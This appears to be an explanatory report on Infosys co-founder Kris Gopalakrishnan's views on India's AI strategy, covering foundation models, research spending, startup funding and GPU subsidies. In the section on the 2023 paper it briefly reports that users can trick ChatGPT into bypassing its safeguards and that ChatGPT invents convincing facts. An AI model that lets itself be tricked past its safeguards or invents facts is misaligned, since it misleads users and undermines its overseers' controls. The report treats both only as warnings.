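# Kris Gopalakrishnan on India's AI ambitions: computing power, research and foundation models

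## Who Gopalakrishnan is, and the first position on ChatGPT in 2023

Senapathy "Kris" Gopalakrishnan is an Indian technology businessman and one of the founders of Infosys, a Bengaluru company that builds and maintains software for corporate clients around the world. He now invests in startups, funds scientific research and advises the state government of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru. Between 2018 and late 2026 he took part publicly in India's debate over whether the country needs large AI models of its own, where the computing power should come from, and who should pay for AI research. He first took a position on ChatGPT in March 2023, in a nine-page paper written with two colleagues. The paper dealt mostly with what companies could do with such tools.

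### Career and interests

Gopalakrishnan earned master's degrees in physics and then computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. He started out as a programmer at Patni Computer Systems. According to itihaasa, a research non-profit he later founded, he developed a real-time control system there for the furnaces of the Rourkela steel plant. *Senapathy Gopalakrishnan*, a profile by OIST, the Okinawa research university on whose board he sits, says he was chief executive of Infosys from June 2007 to August 2011 and vice chairman until October 2014. That same month he became chairman of Axilor Ventures, which Infosys' *S. Gopalakrishnan* describes as an accelerator, a firm that helps startups through their earliest stage.

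Two other roles matter for his views on AI. He chairs itihaasa Research and Digital, which studies how technology and business develop in India and published the 2023 paper. He wrote the paper with itihaasa's chief executive, N. Dayasindhu, and its president, Krishnan Narayanan, who both spent a decade or more at Infosys. He also chairs Karnataka's Vision Group on Information Technology. In edited excerpts from an interview, published by Elets News Network as *Kris Gopalakrishnan*, he said the group's job is to bridge the gap between government and industry by giving the state recommendations, so that industry has a say in policy before the state settles it.

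Gopalakrishnan has a financial stake in some of the markets he discusses, including coding tools and startup funding. His stock exchange filing, *Annual declaration by Promoter* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026), reports 31,853,808 Infosys shares at the end of March 2026, a little under 1% of the company. ("Promoter" is the Indian legal term for founders and controlling shareholders.) His wife, Sudha Gopalakrishnan, held 2.3% in the autumn of 2025, the largest stake of any promoter, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Infosys Promoters to Skip ₹180 Billion Share Buyback* (2025). The family therefore gains if AI makes IT services companies more productive, and loses if clients come to need those companies less. As a startup investor, he also benefits from cheap models to build on and public money for young companies. In the Elets interview, he called AI the most exciting of the technologies Axilor follows.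 These interests do not all favor the same outcomes, and they do not show whether his views are right.

### Making a model and adapting one

*Understanding Generative AI* (Gopalakrishnan, Narayanan and Dayasindhu, 2023) relies on a distinction between foundation models and large language models (LLMs). It uses Stanford University's definition of a foundation model, which is any model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. An LLM is a foundation model trained mainly on text.

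Pre-training is the expensive part. Engineers start with a network whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, are set at random. They feed it text, have it predict each next word, compare the prediction with the actual word, and adjust the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Because the next word is already in the text, nobody needs to label it by hand, and the process can use a good part of the internet. Gopalakrishnan and his co-authors give figures of 175 billion parameters and 499 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) for OpenAI's GPT-3, the predecessor of the GPT-3.5 model behind the first ChatGPT.

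Mohanty (2024), in *Compute for India*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One such unit is a day of work at a million billion calculations per second. Mohanty also gives the total capacity of India's National Supercomputing Mission, a public programme, as 24.83 petaflops. At that capacity, training GPT-3 would have occupied every machine in the programme for about 147 days. This comparison gives only a rough sense of what "training from scratch" meant for anyone in India at the time, because supercomputer ratings and AI training rely on different kinds of arithmetic and no cluster runs at its full rating for months.

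Fine-tuning continues a model's training after pre-training, using a much smaller set of data. For example, a bank can take a model that already handles English and train it on the bank's own customer exchanges, so that it learns the bank's products and manner. The bank pays for this extra training but avoids the cost of teaching a model English.

ChatGPT is a product of this second stage. According to the paper, OpenAI first had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the bot, and trained a GPT model on them. People then ranked the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly, using the scores as a reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the paper credits it for much of ChatGPT's conversational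 feel. The paper calls ChatGPT a new innovation but not a new technology, since both chatbots and LLMs existed before it.

The paper also uses the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's division of the industry into three layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which includes chips and the cloud companies that rent them out. Models run on that infrastructure, and applications, the products people use, are built on the models. OpenAI's case illustrates all three layers. It had access to a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, hosted its training on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and produced GPT-3. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type, is an application built on the GPT models. A company can build applications without owning models or infrastructure, but it then depends on the companies that do own them.

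### What the March 2023 paper recommends

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues advise companies to enter at the top. They write that training from scratch is impractical for "the vast majority of companies" because of the infrastructure, the quantity of data and the cost, and that it is much easier to pick a pre-trained model such as GPT-3 and fine-tune it on company and industry data. They give no rupee or dollar figure for either route. Few readers would have asked for one in early 2023, but its absence means the word "prohibitive" is a judgement they don't support with a calculation.

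One of their examples complicates this position. IBM's Project Wisdom, which writes automation scripts for a single software platform, used a model of only 350 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3. The authors repeat IBM's result that this model was 2.7 times more accurate than the far larger model behind Copilot. IBM was reporting on its own product and a narrow task, and it is not a typical company. But the result suggests a third option besides renting or building a giant model, which is to train a small model for one job. The authors do not explore this option.

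They single out two uses as particularly important for India, from many that include search, health care and customer service. The first is translation between English and the regional languages, which would let banks, online shops, health services and farm advisers reach people who do not use English. Their example is a pilot WhatsApp chatbot that Bhashini, a team at India's IT ministry, was building. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing a demonstration in which a farmer asked in a local language how to get into a government programme. The bot directed him to a web portal. He said he was not going to any portal and wanted the bot to do it for him, and the bot did so.

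The pilot combined ChatGPT, trained further on Indian government documents, with a language model trained on Indian speech and text with help from Bhasha Daan, a project that collects voice recordings from volunteers. So even the paper's showcase for using a foreign model also needed a domestic one, and a government team was putting the two together. The evidence that the bot worked was thin, since it came from a single demo retold by the head of a company that supplied OpenAI's computing. Bhashini itself did grow, and by December 2025 it supported 20 Indian languages and had passed a million downloads, according to *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a backgrounder from PIB, the government's press office.

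The second use is coding, where the authors are writing about the industry all three come from. They list nine jobs for an LLM-based assistant, including explaining old code, translating code between programming languages, finding bugs, and writing test cases and documentation. They cite figures, originally from GitHub's own announcement of a business version of Copilot, that developers finish up to 55% faster with the product and that it produces more than 46% of code. The second figure can only refer to people who were already using Copilot. The authors believe such tools will make developers more productive "but not replace them entirely". They also expect Indian IT companies to release their own coding products "built on proprietary models", but don't specify whose models.

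The paper warns that ChatGPT invents facts and presents them convincingly, and cites the news site CNET, which had to review its AI-written articles after several major errors. It also says that users can trick the model into bypassing its safeguards, that ownership of AI-generated ideas is unsettled, and that firms should be careful about pasting clients' confidential code into public tools. A companion piece from the same month, *How to ensure the fair use of the data* (Gopalakrishnan, Dayasindhu and Narayanan, 2023), discusses the data used to train such models.

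### Companies, and the country

The paper stops short of advising India to leave foundation models to others. Its cost argument is about how companies choose to spend their own money, and a government can have reasons to pay for something that no single firm would, such as security, languages that foreign developers neglect, or a skilled workforce. The authors neither make that case nor reject it. The title is about how India can "leverage" tools like ChatGPT, which takes the tools as given. One can fairly infer from this where the authors' enthusiasm lay, but not their position on public funding.

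The government set out its own position on 7 March 2024, when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.3 billion. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* describes the mission's seven parts, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in parliament, gives the budget for each over five years. Computing capacity gets the most, Rs 4,563 crore. An Innovation Centre, meant to develop Indian foundation models, including multimodal ones that handle images or speech as well as text, gets Rs 1,971 crore, and startup financing gets Rs 1,943 crore. Training and fellowships get Rs 883 crore, applications Rs 689 crore, a platform for datasets Rs 200 crore, and work on safe and trusted AI Rs 20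 crore, with the rest going to overheads.

The 2023 paper focused almost entirely on applications, but the cabinet gave the mission's centre for building models almost three times as much money as its applications programme. The budget lines overlap somewhat, since computing and startup money can also support applications. Still, the cabinet clearly considered home-grown models worth public money, a question the paper did not address.

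### Cost and coding by 2026

By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 for large multimodal models and 8 for small language models, and had approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to a report by the news agency ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The subsidies mainly change who pays for training, which is still expensive, and the selected proposals still have to be turned into finished models. But Indian firms no longer all face the choice the paper described, between fine-tuning a model and paying a prohibitive bill. PIB's list of the first twelve teams includes a laboratory of Tech Mahindra, an IT services company of exactly the kind the paper's argument was meant to cover.

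The old advice may even have been ambitious for most firms. Mohanty reported in 2024, on what he called anecdotal evidence, that most Indian startups used their computing power to run AI models, not to train or even fine-tune them.

The forecast about programmers has proved less accurate. It was a common view when the paper came out. That same month N. R. Narayana Murthy, another Infosys founder, dismissed fears that ChatGPT would take people's jobs, according to Dhanrajani's *'ChatGPT or AI will not replace humans'* (Business Today, 2023). In December 2026 Murthy told an audience at the Indian Institute of Technology in Gandhinagar that AI is increasingly replacing routine coding, testing and documentation, according to IANS's *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator* (2026). The paper had listed testing and documentation among the jobs where the tools would only assist. Murthy also urged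 companies to keep hiring graduates and to retrain staff whose work is changing, so he does not expect programmers to disappear.

The 2023 sentence is still strictly true, but only because of the word "entirely". An IT company could halve its programming staff without contradicting it. Most readers would have taken away a more comforting message, that the tools help with the work without eliminating jobs. That is much harder to defend now that one of the industry's founders describes routine tasks being replaced. His lecture is testimony rather than payroll data, so it cannot show how many jobs have been lost.

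Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, sounded more optimistic in June 2026, saying that AI will not replace IT companies and will help those that adapt quickly to expand (IANS, *AI will not replace IT firms, it will amplify them*, 2026). This does not really conflict with Murthy's view, because a company can grow while needing fewer people for each project. Gopalakrishnan's remarks in the Elets interview are consistent with both views. He said that the industry had come through earlier disruptions stronger, and that in an AI-driven transformation government and companies would have to work together to retrain the industry's workforce.

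## Research spending, scientists and startups, 2018 to late 2026

The 2023 paper was about using existing models. Gopalakrishnan's older and most often repeated argument is about what India should produce itself. He holds that the country will gain from AI only if it spends much more on research and gets better at turning the results into products. He made this argument in writing in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and was still making it in November 2026.

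### The 2018 survey of AI researchers

Gopalakrishnan's non-profit, itihaasa Research and Digital, interviewed 25 researchers for *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Research in India* (2018). Fifteen worked at universities, and most of the others worked at startups or at multinationals such as Google, Amazon and IBM. None worked at an Indian IT services company. itihaasa estimated that India had only 50 to 75 principal researchers in the field, so the fifteen academics were a sizeable share of a small community, though not a random sample.

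The researchers complained most consistently about a shortage of good research students. itihaasa estimated that about 100 graduate in AI each year in India and 2,000 in China. These figures are rough, because the same survey also counted AI PhDs using LinkedIn profiles and found 386 in India and 413 in China. The Chinese count is consistent with 2,000 new graduates a year only if most Chinese researchers are not on LinkedIn.

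The next problem was computing power. The older Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) had clusters of 70 to 100 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) each, while Canada's national AI infrastructure had more than 3,000. The researchers also described poor labelled data, professors who rarely worked together, and many small practical obstacles. One said a faculty member could spend only Rs 300,000 on international travel over three years. Another said the air conditioning in the GPU rooms kept failing.

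The academics itihaasa interviewed mostly did not complain about research grants. It concluded that university AI researchers seemed to have adequate funding, and over 90% of the academics had received money from private industry or consulted for it. Yet in a foreword that he alone signed, Gopalakrishnan called for India to raise research spending from 0.8% of GDP to 3%, half from government and half from private sources. The interviews don't establish a need for that increase. More students and GPUs would cost money, but the sums for AI alone were small. One researcher estimated that a university lab needed 50 to 60 GPUs, which would cost a total of Rs 1.1 crore to Rs 1.4 crore for the cheapest ones. The 3% target is better read as Gopalakrishnan's view of Indian science in general.

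The publication data are stronger evidence of a problem. Between 2013 and 2017 India ranked third in the world for the number of AI papers, but its papers averaged about 1.5 citations, against 2.9 for American papers and 3.1 for Chinese ones. In Pulakkat's *Set ambitious project goals* (2021), an interview for an IIT Madras magazine, Gopalakrishnan blamed the small scale and modest goals of research projects, not the quality of Indian scientists. He said a typical project consisted of a professor, a couple of PhD students and a small budget, and everybody was happy once they had published a paper. He wanted large programmes with ambitious goals, and had funded some himself in brain research.

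itihaasa's recommendations in 2018 included fellowships to bring professors back from abroad, a national GPU facility, Indian datasets, and closer ties between laboratories and startups. The case for Indian datasets was practical: a vision system for self-driving cars that worked at about 80% efficiency in Western conditions might manage only 40% on Indian roads. On startups, about 40% of the interviewees were already working with one or had one growing out of their lab, and itihaasa thought this might be the quickest way to get research into use.

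### Advice to companies in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Gopalakrishnan made three recommendations to companies at Innoverge, an event run by the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), Businessworld reported. He said they should spend much more on research and development (R&D), track how much of their current revenue comes from products introduced in the last three years, and look for ideas outside the company. He also asked Karnataka to place its Centres of Excellence near universities and to house companies' research teams in them. His model was the IT services company TCS, which had moved research teams into six IITs.

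Under the revenue test, a company that sells Rs 100 crore of goods a year, including Rs 15 crore from products launched in the past three years, scores 15%. The test would show when a research budget has grown for years without producing anything customers want. It suits a drug maker or a machine builder better than an IT services company, which mostly sells its engineers' time and could raise its score by renaming an old service.

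A year later, at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, he said companies should work out what share of revenue comes from products and technology introduced in the last five years, and that half of their R&D should happen outside the company, as Das reported in *Bengaluru Tech Summit 2025* (2025). The revenue test is looser than his earlier one, since any firm will score at least as well over five years as over three. The R&D demand is harder to meet, but he didn't define "outside", which could cover a university contract, a joint project with a startup or an investment in one. It also does little by itself for a company that barely does research, since half of a very small budget would fund little outside work.

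AI Spectrum India covered the same summit and paraphrased him as saying that India should now create foundational technologies in AI, chips and quantum computing "rather than merely deploying them". If the paraphrase is fair, his emphasis had shifted somewhat from the 2023 paper, which advised picking a ready-made model and fine-tuning it. The two positions are compatible, because the paper's advice was for ordinary companies and he was now describing an ambition for the country.

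In an interview at the summit, summarised in telecomlive's *R&D investments will decide India's AI tech gains*, Gopalakrishnan compared AI now with computing in the 1980s. He said AI was at the very beginning and would affect industries for the next 30 to 50 years, "maybe faster". He had told Pulakkat he learned from the IT industry that an emerging technology offers huge openings to entrepreneurs who get in at the right time. The comparison with the 1980s implies that most of the opportunity is still ahead, which is encouraging for a latecomer.

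The comparison with the 1980s also weakens his main point. India built an IT industry that itihaasa put at 9.3% of GDP in 2018, largely by selling services that relied on other countries' chips and software. That history could suggest that India should do the same again. To reject that conclusion, Gopalakrishnan needs a reason why AI is different. One possible reason is that AI tools can now do part of the work that services companies sell, which he did not have to worry about in 1985.

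### From the laboratory to the market

On 17 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Gopalakrishnan explained why so little Indian research ends up as a product. "We don't have that kind of ecosystem and culture yet," he told ANI in an interview published by Lokmat Times as *India has to translate research into products to build deep tech ecosystem* (2026). Deep-tech startups, whose products rest on new scientific or engineering research, usually begin in laboratories. So India needs places where scientists and companies meet, and he expected capital, including foreign capital, to follow.

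One of his two examples was the research park at IIT Madras, which puts companies' researchers next to academic ones. The other was a scheme CII was piloting, in which established companies describe problems they need solved and CII matches them with startups. The CII scheme seems more promising for a young company because it offers a possible customer rather than only proximity to researchers. Dinamalar's *Develop strong AI, deep-tech ecosystem to secure India's growth* (2026) reports that he made much the same points in Bengaluru two weeks later.

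He had sounded more confident in 2021, when Pulakkat asked whether India could turn brain research into products. He answered "I believe so" and pointed to the same research park. Five years later, he said there were few such examples.

The 2018 survey described a new government programme for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with sensors and machines. According to the Department of Science and Technology's magazine *Dream 2047* (2026), the programme now runs 25 hubs at research institutions and has supported 1,872 technologies and products and nearly 1,000 startups. These figures don't measure how many of the products sell. In the same issue, Abhay Karandikar, a former head of the department, says turning research into products has historically been a major challenge for India, so the government and Gopalakrishnan agree at least on the problem.

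### The gap in rupees

Gopalakrishnan's target for India's R&D spending, 3% of GDP, is still best known from the 2018 foreword. The latest official figures are for 2023–24, when India spent Rs 2.45 lakh crore (Rs 2.45 trillion) on R&D, or 0.84% of GDP, according to ANI's *India R&D Spending Hits Rs 2.45 Lakh Crore; Private Sector Leads* (2026). ANI also gives the comparison figures used by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, which are 2.6% for China, 3.4% for the United States and 5.3% for South Korea.

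Those two Indian numbers imply a GDP of about Rs 292 lakh crore, which allows a rough estimate of what each level of spending would have cost that year.

| Level of R&D spending | Share of GDP | Total, Rs lakh crore | Extra needed, Rs lakh crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2023–24 | 0.84% | 2.45 | – |
| China's level | 2.6% | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Gopalakrishnan's target | 3% | 8.75 | 6.3 |
| US level | 3.4% | 9.9 | 7.5 |

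The extra Rs 6.3 lakh crore needed every year is about sixty times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission. It would pay for all kinds of research, with only part going to AI. The government's target is lower, at about 2% of GDP, according to Prokerala's *India to lift R&D spending to 2 pc of GDP* (2026).

Gopalakrishnan's foreword put China's research spending at 4% of GDP in 2018, which was almost certainly too high. China spent 1.49% in 2007, according to Business Standard's *India's R&D inflection moment* (2026), and NITI Aayog's more recent figure is 2.6%. India is far behind China, but the gap is smaller than the foreword implied.

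His even split between public and private money is also unusual. Companies account for 75% to 79% of R&D in advanced economies, India's economic affairs secretary, Anuradha Thakur, said in IANS's *India Needs More Private R&D Investment* (2026). At those proportions, the American government and universities together contribute less than 0.9% of GDP. Gopalakrishnan's plan would raise the Indian government's contribution from about 0.4% of GDP to 1.5%.

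Private research spending has grown faster. He put it at 0.2% of GDP in 2018, and ANI's figures for 2023–24 work out at a little over 0.4%. Some of that increase may reflect a change in measurement. In The India Forum's *India's R&D Boom Is Part Statistics, Part Reality* (2026), Sunil Mani and Anurag Anand write that recorded business R&D rose by 64.7% in 2021–22, to about Rs 85,600 crore, partly because the official survey began to cover more firms. They accept that companies are also spending more. The private share of total research spending is uncertain too. Thakur put it at 41%, Ashish Dhawan and Anisha Grover put it at 45% in their Business Standard column, and ANI's rupee figures imply 52%.

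Dhawan and Grover note that defence, space and atomic energy take over 60% of the central government's scientific spending, and that higher education receives 12.6% of all Indian R&D spending. Gopalakrishnan believes deep-tech companies begin in university laboratories. If he is right, India could spend 3% of GDP on R&D and still underfund those laboratories.

### What a seed cheque buys

Axilor, the firm Gopalakrishnan chairs, invests at the pre-seed and seed stages. Pre-seed funding lets founders develop an idea, seed funding usually pays for a first product and first customers, and a Series A is normally the first large round from venture capital firms. Axilor's first fund, launched in 2018, had Rs 200 crore, then about $30 million, and made investments of up to roughly $500,000. Gopalakrishnan described it in Inc42's *Axilor Ventures Launches A $30 Mn Seed Fund* as a pipeline for venture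 capitalists, because too few startups were reaching Series A in good shape.

Axilor's second fund, announced in 2022, was meant to be $100 million. According to CEO Insights India's *Early-stage investor Axilor launches second fund of $100-million*, Axilor planned to invest $750,000 to $1 million in each startup for a 10% to 12% stake, then another $2 million to $3 million in those that did well. The initial terms value a startup at about $6 million to $10 million. Axilor hoped to back 100 to 125 new companies while keeping almost 30% of the money for existing companies and similar opportunities. Investing $750,000 in each of 100 companies would cost $75 million, more than the roughly $70 million remaining, so the plan relied on reinvesting the proceeds from early successes.

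Most of this money was not for deep tech. Axilor intended a large part of the second fund for companies that sell software to other businesses, and its portfolio included restaurant-management software, financial technology and digital entertainment. The clearest AI company among those named is Niramai, which screens for breast cancer. In 2018 itihaasa had listed it among startups using AI to detect disease early. Gopalakrishnan's investments have been more conventional than his speeches, partly because of the size of the cheques.

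Engineers at IIT Madras were designing a family of Indian processors called Shakti. Itihaasa's 2018 survey put the cost of prototypes for a set of reference chips at Rs 25 crore, and industry would then have to pay to turn the prototypes into products. The largest usual cheque from Axilor's first fund, about Rs 3.4 crore, would have covered less than a seventh of the prototype cost. A $1 million cheque from the second fund, about Rs 8 crore at the time, would have covered about a third. The company would have needed a follow-on investment to complete the prototypes, and it would still not have had a product to sell.

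A chip startup needs far more money than one that builds an application on somebody else's model. One early Axilor cheque would have easily paid for the GPUs for a whole university lab in 2018. So seed funding of this kind suits AI applications fairly well but is a poor fit for chips or large foundation models.

Deep-tech founders seem to lack later-stage funding. itihaasa published a report on these companies, *Driving Deep-Tech Startups in India*, in January 2025. In December 2026, a survey released with TiE Delhi-NCR, an entrepreneurs' network, found that 95% of deep-tech companies had field-tested or commercially deployed their technology, yet 87% were unfunded or still at the pre-seed or seed stage (Prokerala, *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge*, 2026). Entrepreneurs have an interest in saying they need capital, but if this many companies with working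 technology cannot raise a Series A, that is a real problem.

The government's Rs 1 lakh crore Research, Development and Innovation Fund is an attempt to fill the funding gap. It supports AI among other fields and can cover up to half of a project's cost for 10 to 15 years without collateral, but a startup must find the rest elsewhere.

### Why companies spend so little

India's large companies, including IT services firms, have made good profits for decades and put little of them into research. Gopalakrishnan co-founded one of those firms, Infosys, and ran it for four years, so his argument is open to an objection. Why should anyone expect companies to behave differently now, or the public to make up the difference?

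He gave his most direct answer in an interview from 12 November 2026, Business Standard's *Indian firms must step up acquisitions to boost innovation* (2026). He conceded that established companies put less than 1% into research and said they should raise that to 3%. (He presumably meant a share of revenue, which would make this a separate target from 3% of GDP.) He explained the low spending by asking, "If you're very profitable, why take more risks?" A manager whose company is growing expects to be punished for a mistake but not greatly rewarded for a successful gamble.

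This is candid, and it seems true of IT services, where clients pay for reliable work and shareholders have come to expect steady profits. He did not say what Infosys should have done differently under him. The Infosys Foundation did give Rs 24 crore in 2016 for an AI centre at IIIT Delhi, a technology university, but that was philanthropy and didn't require the company to bet on a product.

He proposes that every company set aside a pool of money for risky investments in startups, work with venture capitalists, and buy more startups once they have succeeded. He cited Meta, Google and Microsoft as companies that had acquired technology this way. A pool makes sense if fear of blame is the obstacle, because everyone knows in advance that some of the money will be lost. It helps less if the obstacle is weak demand. ThePrint's *India's tech ambitions need private sector investment in R&D* attributes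 companies' caution to a domestic market that often fails to reward distinctive technology. In that case, a risk pool would mostly fund products that Indian customers won't pay extra for. CII's matching scheme, by contrast, starts from something a customer wants.

The American examples are also of limited use. Meta, Google and Microsoft bought startups while running very large research operations of their own, so they had people who could judge what they were buying and build on it afterwards. An Indian company that does almost no research would struggle to judge what it was buying. Gopalakrishnan also has a financial interest in such acquisitions as a startup investor, since a sale to a large company is one of the main ways a fund like Axilor's gets its money back.

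He was still optimistic. He told Business Standard that the number of deep-tech startups had risen from 450 to 4,500 and that he wanted 45,000 within ten years. The government's count was above 6,000 in June 2026, according to New India Samachar (2026), so the total varies considerably by source. He also acknowledged that taking research to market needs significantly more money than the research itself, and that this money is at greater risk. A first investment of $1 million in each of the additional 40,500 companies would total about $40 billion. According to the industry body Nasscom, Indian startups raised $7.4 billion in 2024, including $1.6 billion for deep tech.

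## Computing power: from Indian GPU clusters to low-power chips, 2025 and 2026

Gopalakrishnan wants India to create more of its own technology, including the machines that AI runs on. In October 2025 he called for data centres and GPU clusters inside the country as part of "technology autonomy", by which he means not depending on foreign technology and capital at scale. In February 2026 he added that India should invest in low-power computing, meaning chip designs that do the same AI work with much less electricity. India can already buy GPU time, which the government subsidises, but the low-power chips are still mostly in laboratories.

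### The call for technology autonomy

He gave the October speech in Bengaluru, at a summit run by the magazine Business Today. The magazine's account, Oberoi's *From IT to AI* (2025), paraphrases his reasoning and quotes only "technology autonomy" and one other short phrase.

The argument is roughly that AI will change industries as deeply as computers did. Companies abroad are investing many billions of dollars in it, and India cannot keep relying on foreign technology and capital on that scale. It should therefore build computing infrastructure at home and make more data, such as anonymised health records, openly available. Indian IT companies, which have money, experienced managers and loyal clients around the world, could then create new AI products.

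The size of the foreign investment is a reason to worry about dependence, but also a reason to doubt that India can afford the alternative. Oberoi's account includes no budget, number of GPUs, or limit on the dependence Gopalakrishnan would accept.

His models were UPI, India's instant payment system, and Aadhaar, its biometric identity scheme, both shared public systems that private companies build services on. They are a good model for health data, because hospitals would need common formats and access rules, much as banks did for payments. They fit GPU clusters less well, because a network can handle one more payment at almost no cost, whereas a GPU training one team's model cannot train another's at the same time, and its owner must replace it after some years.

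Opening up the data would also take work. The Wire describes Indian data as siloed, unlabelled and hard to access. Removing names from health records doesn't always make patients anonymous, since a birth date, a district and a rare diagnosis may together identify someone. Gopalakrishnan did ask for robust data protection laws in the same speech.

### What the government's GPU scheme provides

The IndiaAI Mission's computing scheme was already running when Gopalakrishnan spoke. Private companies own the GPUs and bid to supply time on them at the lowest hourly price. Approved startups, researchers and public bodies apply for GPU time through a portal, and the government pays part of the bill. By June 2026 the scheme offered more than 38,000 GPUs, against an initial target of 10,000, at around Rs 65 per GPU-hour, according to *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026).

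Running 1,000 GPUs for 30 days takes 720,000 GPU-hours, which costs about Rs 4.7 crore at that price. The average winning bid after three rounds was nearly Rs 115 an hour, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, a chip well suited to training, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Before any subsidy, the same month of work would cost Rs 8.3 crore at the average bid, or Rs 10.1 crore on H100s.

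That is enough for a useful amount of training. An H100 is rated at about one petaflop per second for this kind of arithmetic. If the cluster ran at 40% of its rated speed, it would do about 12,000 petaflop/s-days of work in a month, more than three times what it took to train GPT-3. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the leading models of 2026 need far more.

Few projects get close to 1,000 GPUs for a month. In August 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. All 38,000 GPUs running together could supply those hours in about ten days. The average project received about 39,000 hours, equivalent to 55 GPUs for one month. A researcher in itihaasa's 2018 survey thought a single university lab needed a cluster of about that size permanently. The government listed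 its 20 foundation-model proposals separately, so these totals may leave out some of the heaviest users.

Even so, demand seems to be weak. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026. The government was therefore likely to encourage the suppliers to sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates. Under new terms for the next 10,000 GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply.

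This moves the risk of idle machines from the suppliers to the government, and the risk is large. Running 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years comes to 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times the total sanctioned by August. At the average bid of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, that would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Mission's computing budget of Rs 4,563 crore. The government would presumably negotiate a lower price for a five-year purchase, and users would pay back some of the cost, but the government would need far more users than it has now.

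### Why cheap GPUs are not enough

Weak demand at a subsidised price supports the main criticism of the scheme, that India lacks other things more than it lacks chips. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs an R&D company attached to the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, told Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages to train on. He also said India was short of researchers who work on new model architectures and on selecting training data. The Mission budgets less than a twentieth as much for its dataset platform as for computing.

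Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that the scheme's seven-day limit on leases made fine-tuning risky, and that startups wanted predictable access more than cheaper access. A month-long training run would need four renewals. Subbarao complained of past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an Indian AI supercomputer, and said many of the scheme's GPUs were better for running models than for training them. The complaint about GPUs must refer mainly to those added later, since 12,896 of the 18,693 in the first round were H100s, which are well suited to training.

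The best reply to this criticism is that the shortage of GPUs was a real obstacle, and that other obstacles show up once it is removed. Researchers complained of a lack of computing power in 2018, and teams with government support have since launched models of up to 105 billion parameters. Gopalakrishnan's speech asked for data and new skills as well as GPUs, so the criticism applies more to the Mission's priorities than to his argument. Still, the criticism suggests that better datasets and longer leases would now do more good than another 10,000 GPUs.

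### What an Indian cluster protects against

A cluster in India gives its users some independence. Their data can stay in the country, they pay in rupees, and a foreign cloud company cannot close their accounts. If a foreign government banned chip sales to India, the GPUs already installed would probably keep working for years.

But India could not easily replace these chips or add newer ones. The chips in the scheme come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Google, all American companies. GPUs are also "primarily manufactured in one country", according to *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a blog post from the government's e-governance division, NeGD. The post doesn't name the country, which is presumably Taiwan. An Indian cluster therefore makes India less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but it still depends on foreign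 chip designers and factories.

The Core, an Indian business site, argues that real protection would require India to develop its own advanced chips. That is much harder than building data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that papers on the subject mostly treat computing power as something to procure.

### The low-power proposal

Gopalakrishnan told ANI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that "we have to look at low-power computing," Asianet Newsable reported. He said research in the field could create the next generation of processors for AI, but did not say which designs he had in mind.

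The government's scheme uses too little electricity to explain the urgency. If all 38,000 GPUs drew 700 watts each, the maximum for an H100, they would need about 27 megawatts before cooling. India had 476 gigawatts of generating capacity in June 2025, according to the news service 360info, so this is less than a hundredth of one percent of the total. Electricity is also a small part of the price. At an assumed Rs 8 per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses less than Rs 6 of electricity an hour, compared with a bid price of Rs 140.

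Electricity matters much more at the scale the largest AI companies are planning. 360info cites press reports that OpenAI wants 250 gigawatts of capacity by 2033, more than half of India's total generating capacity in 2025. Gopalakrishnan has written more about small battery-powered devices, where electricity use also matters.

Gopalakrishnan wrote the foreword to *The Architectural Imperative*, a report on brain-inspired hardware that IISc and itihaasa Research and Digital published in April 2026. He wrote that such chips could put AI into health monitors, farm sensors, drones and satellites without sending the data to a distant data centre. He called India's leadership in this hardware "a strategic necessity".

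Only the foreword is in Gopalakrishnan's name, and the report is closer to a pitch than an independent assessment. Its experts, Sreetosh Goswami and Navakanta Bhat, are developing the technology at IISc. Pratiksha Trust, a charity of which Gopalakrishnan is a trustee, has funded a project at their centre. The report also repeats a projection that computing could consume all the world's energy generation by 2040 if trends continue. This is not a useful forecast, because rising electricity prices would stop the growth long before it reached that point.

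### Doing the arithmetic inside the memory

Ordinary computers store data in one place and process it in another, and moving it between the two is a real physical bottleneck, which engineers call the memory wall. To produce each word, a language model multiplies its inputs by its parameters, which the processor has to fetch from memory. For a model the size of GPT-3, at two bytes per parameter, that means moving 350 gigabytes. Goswami says that moving data can take up to a thousand times as much energy as switching the memory elements themselves.

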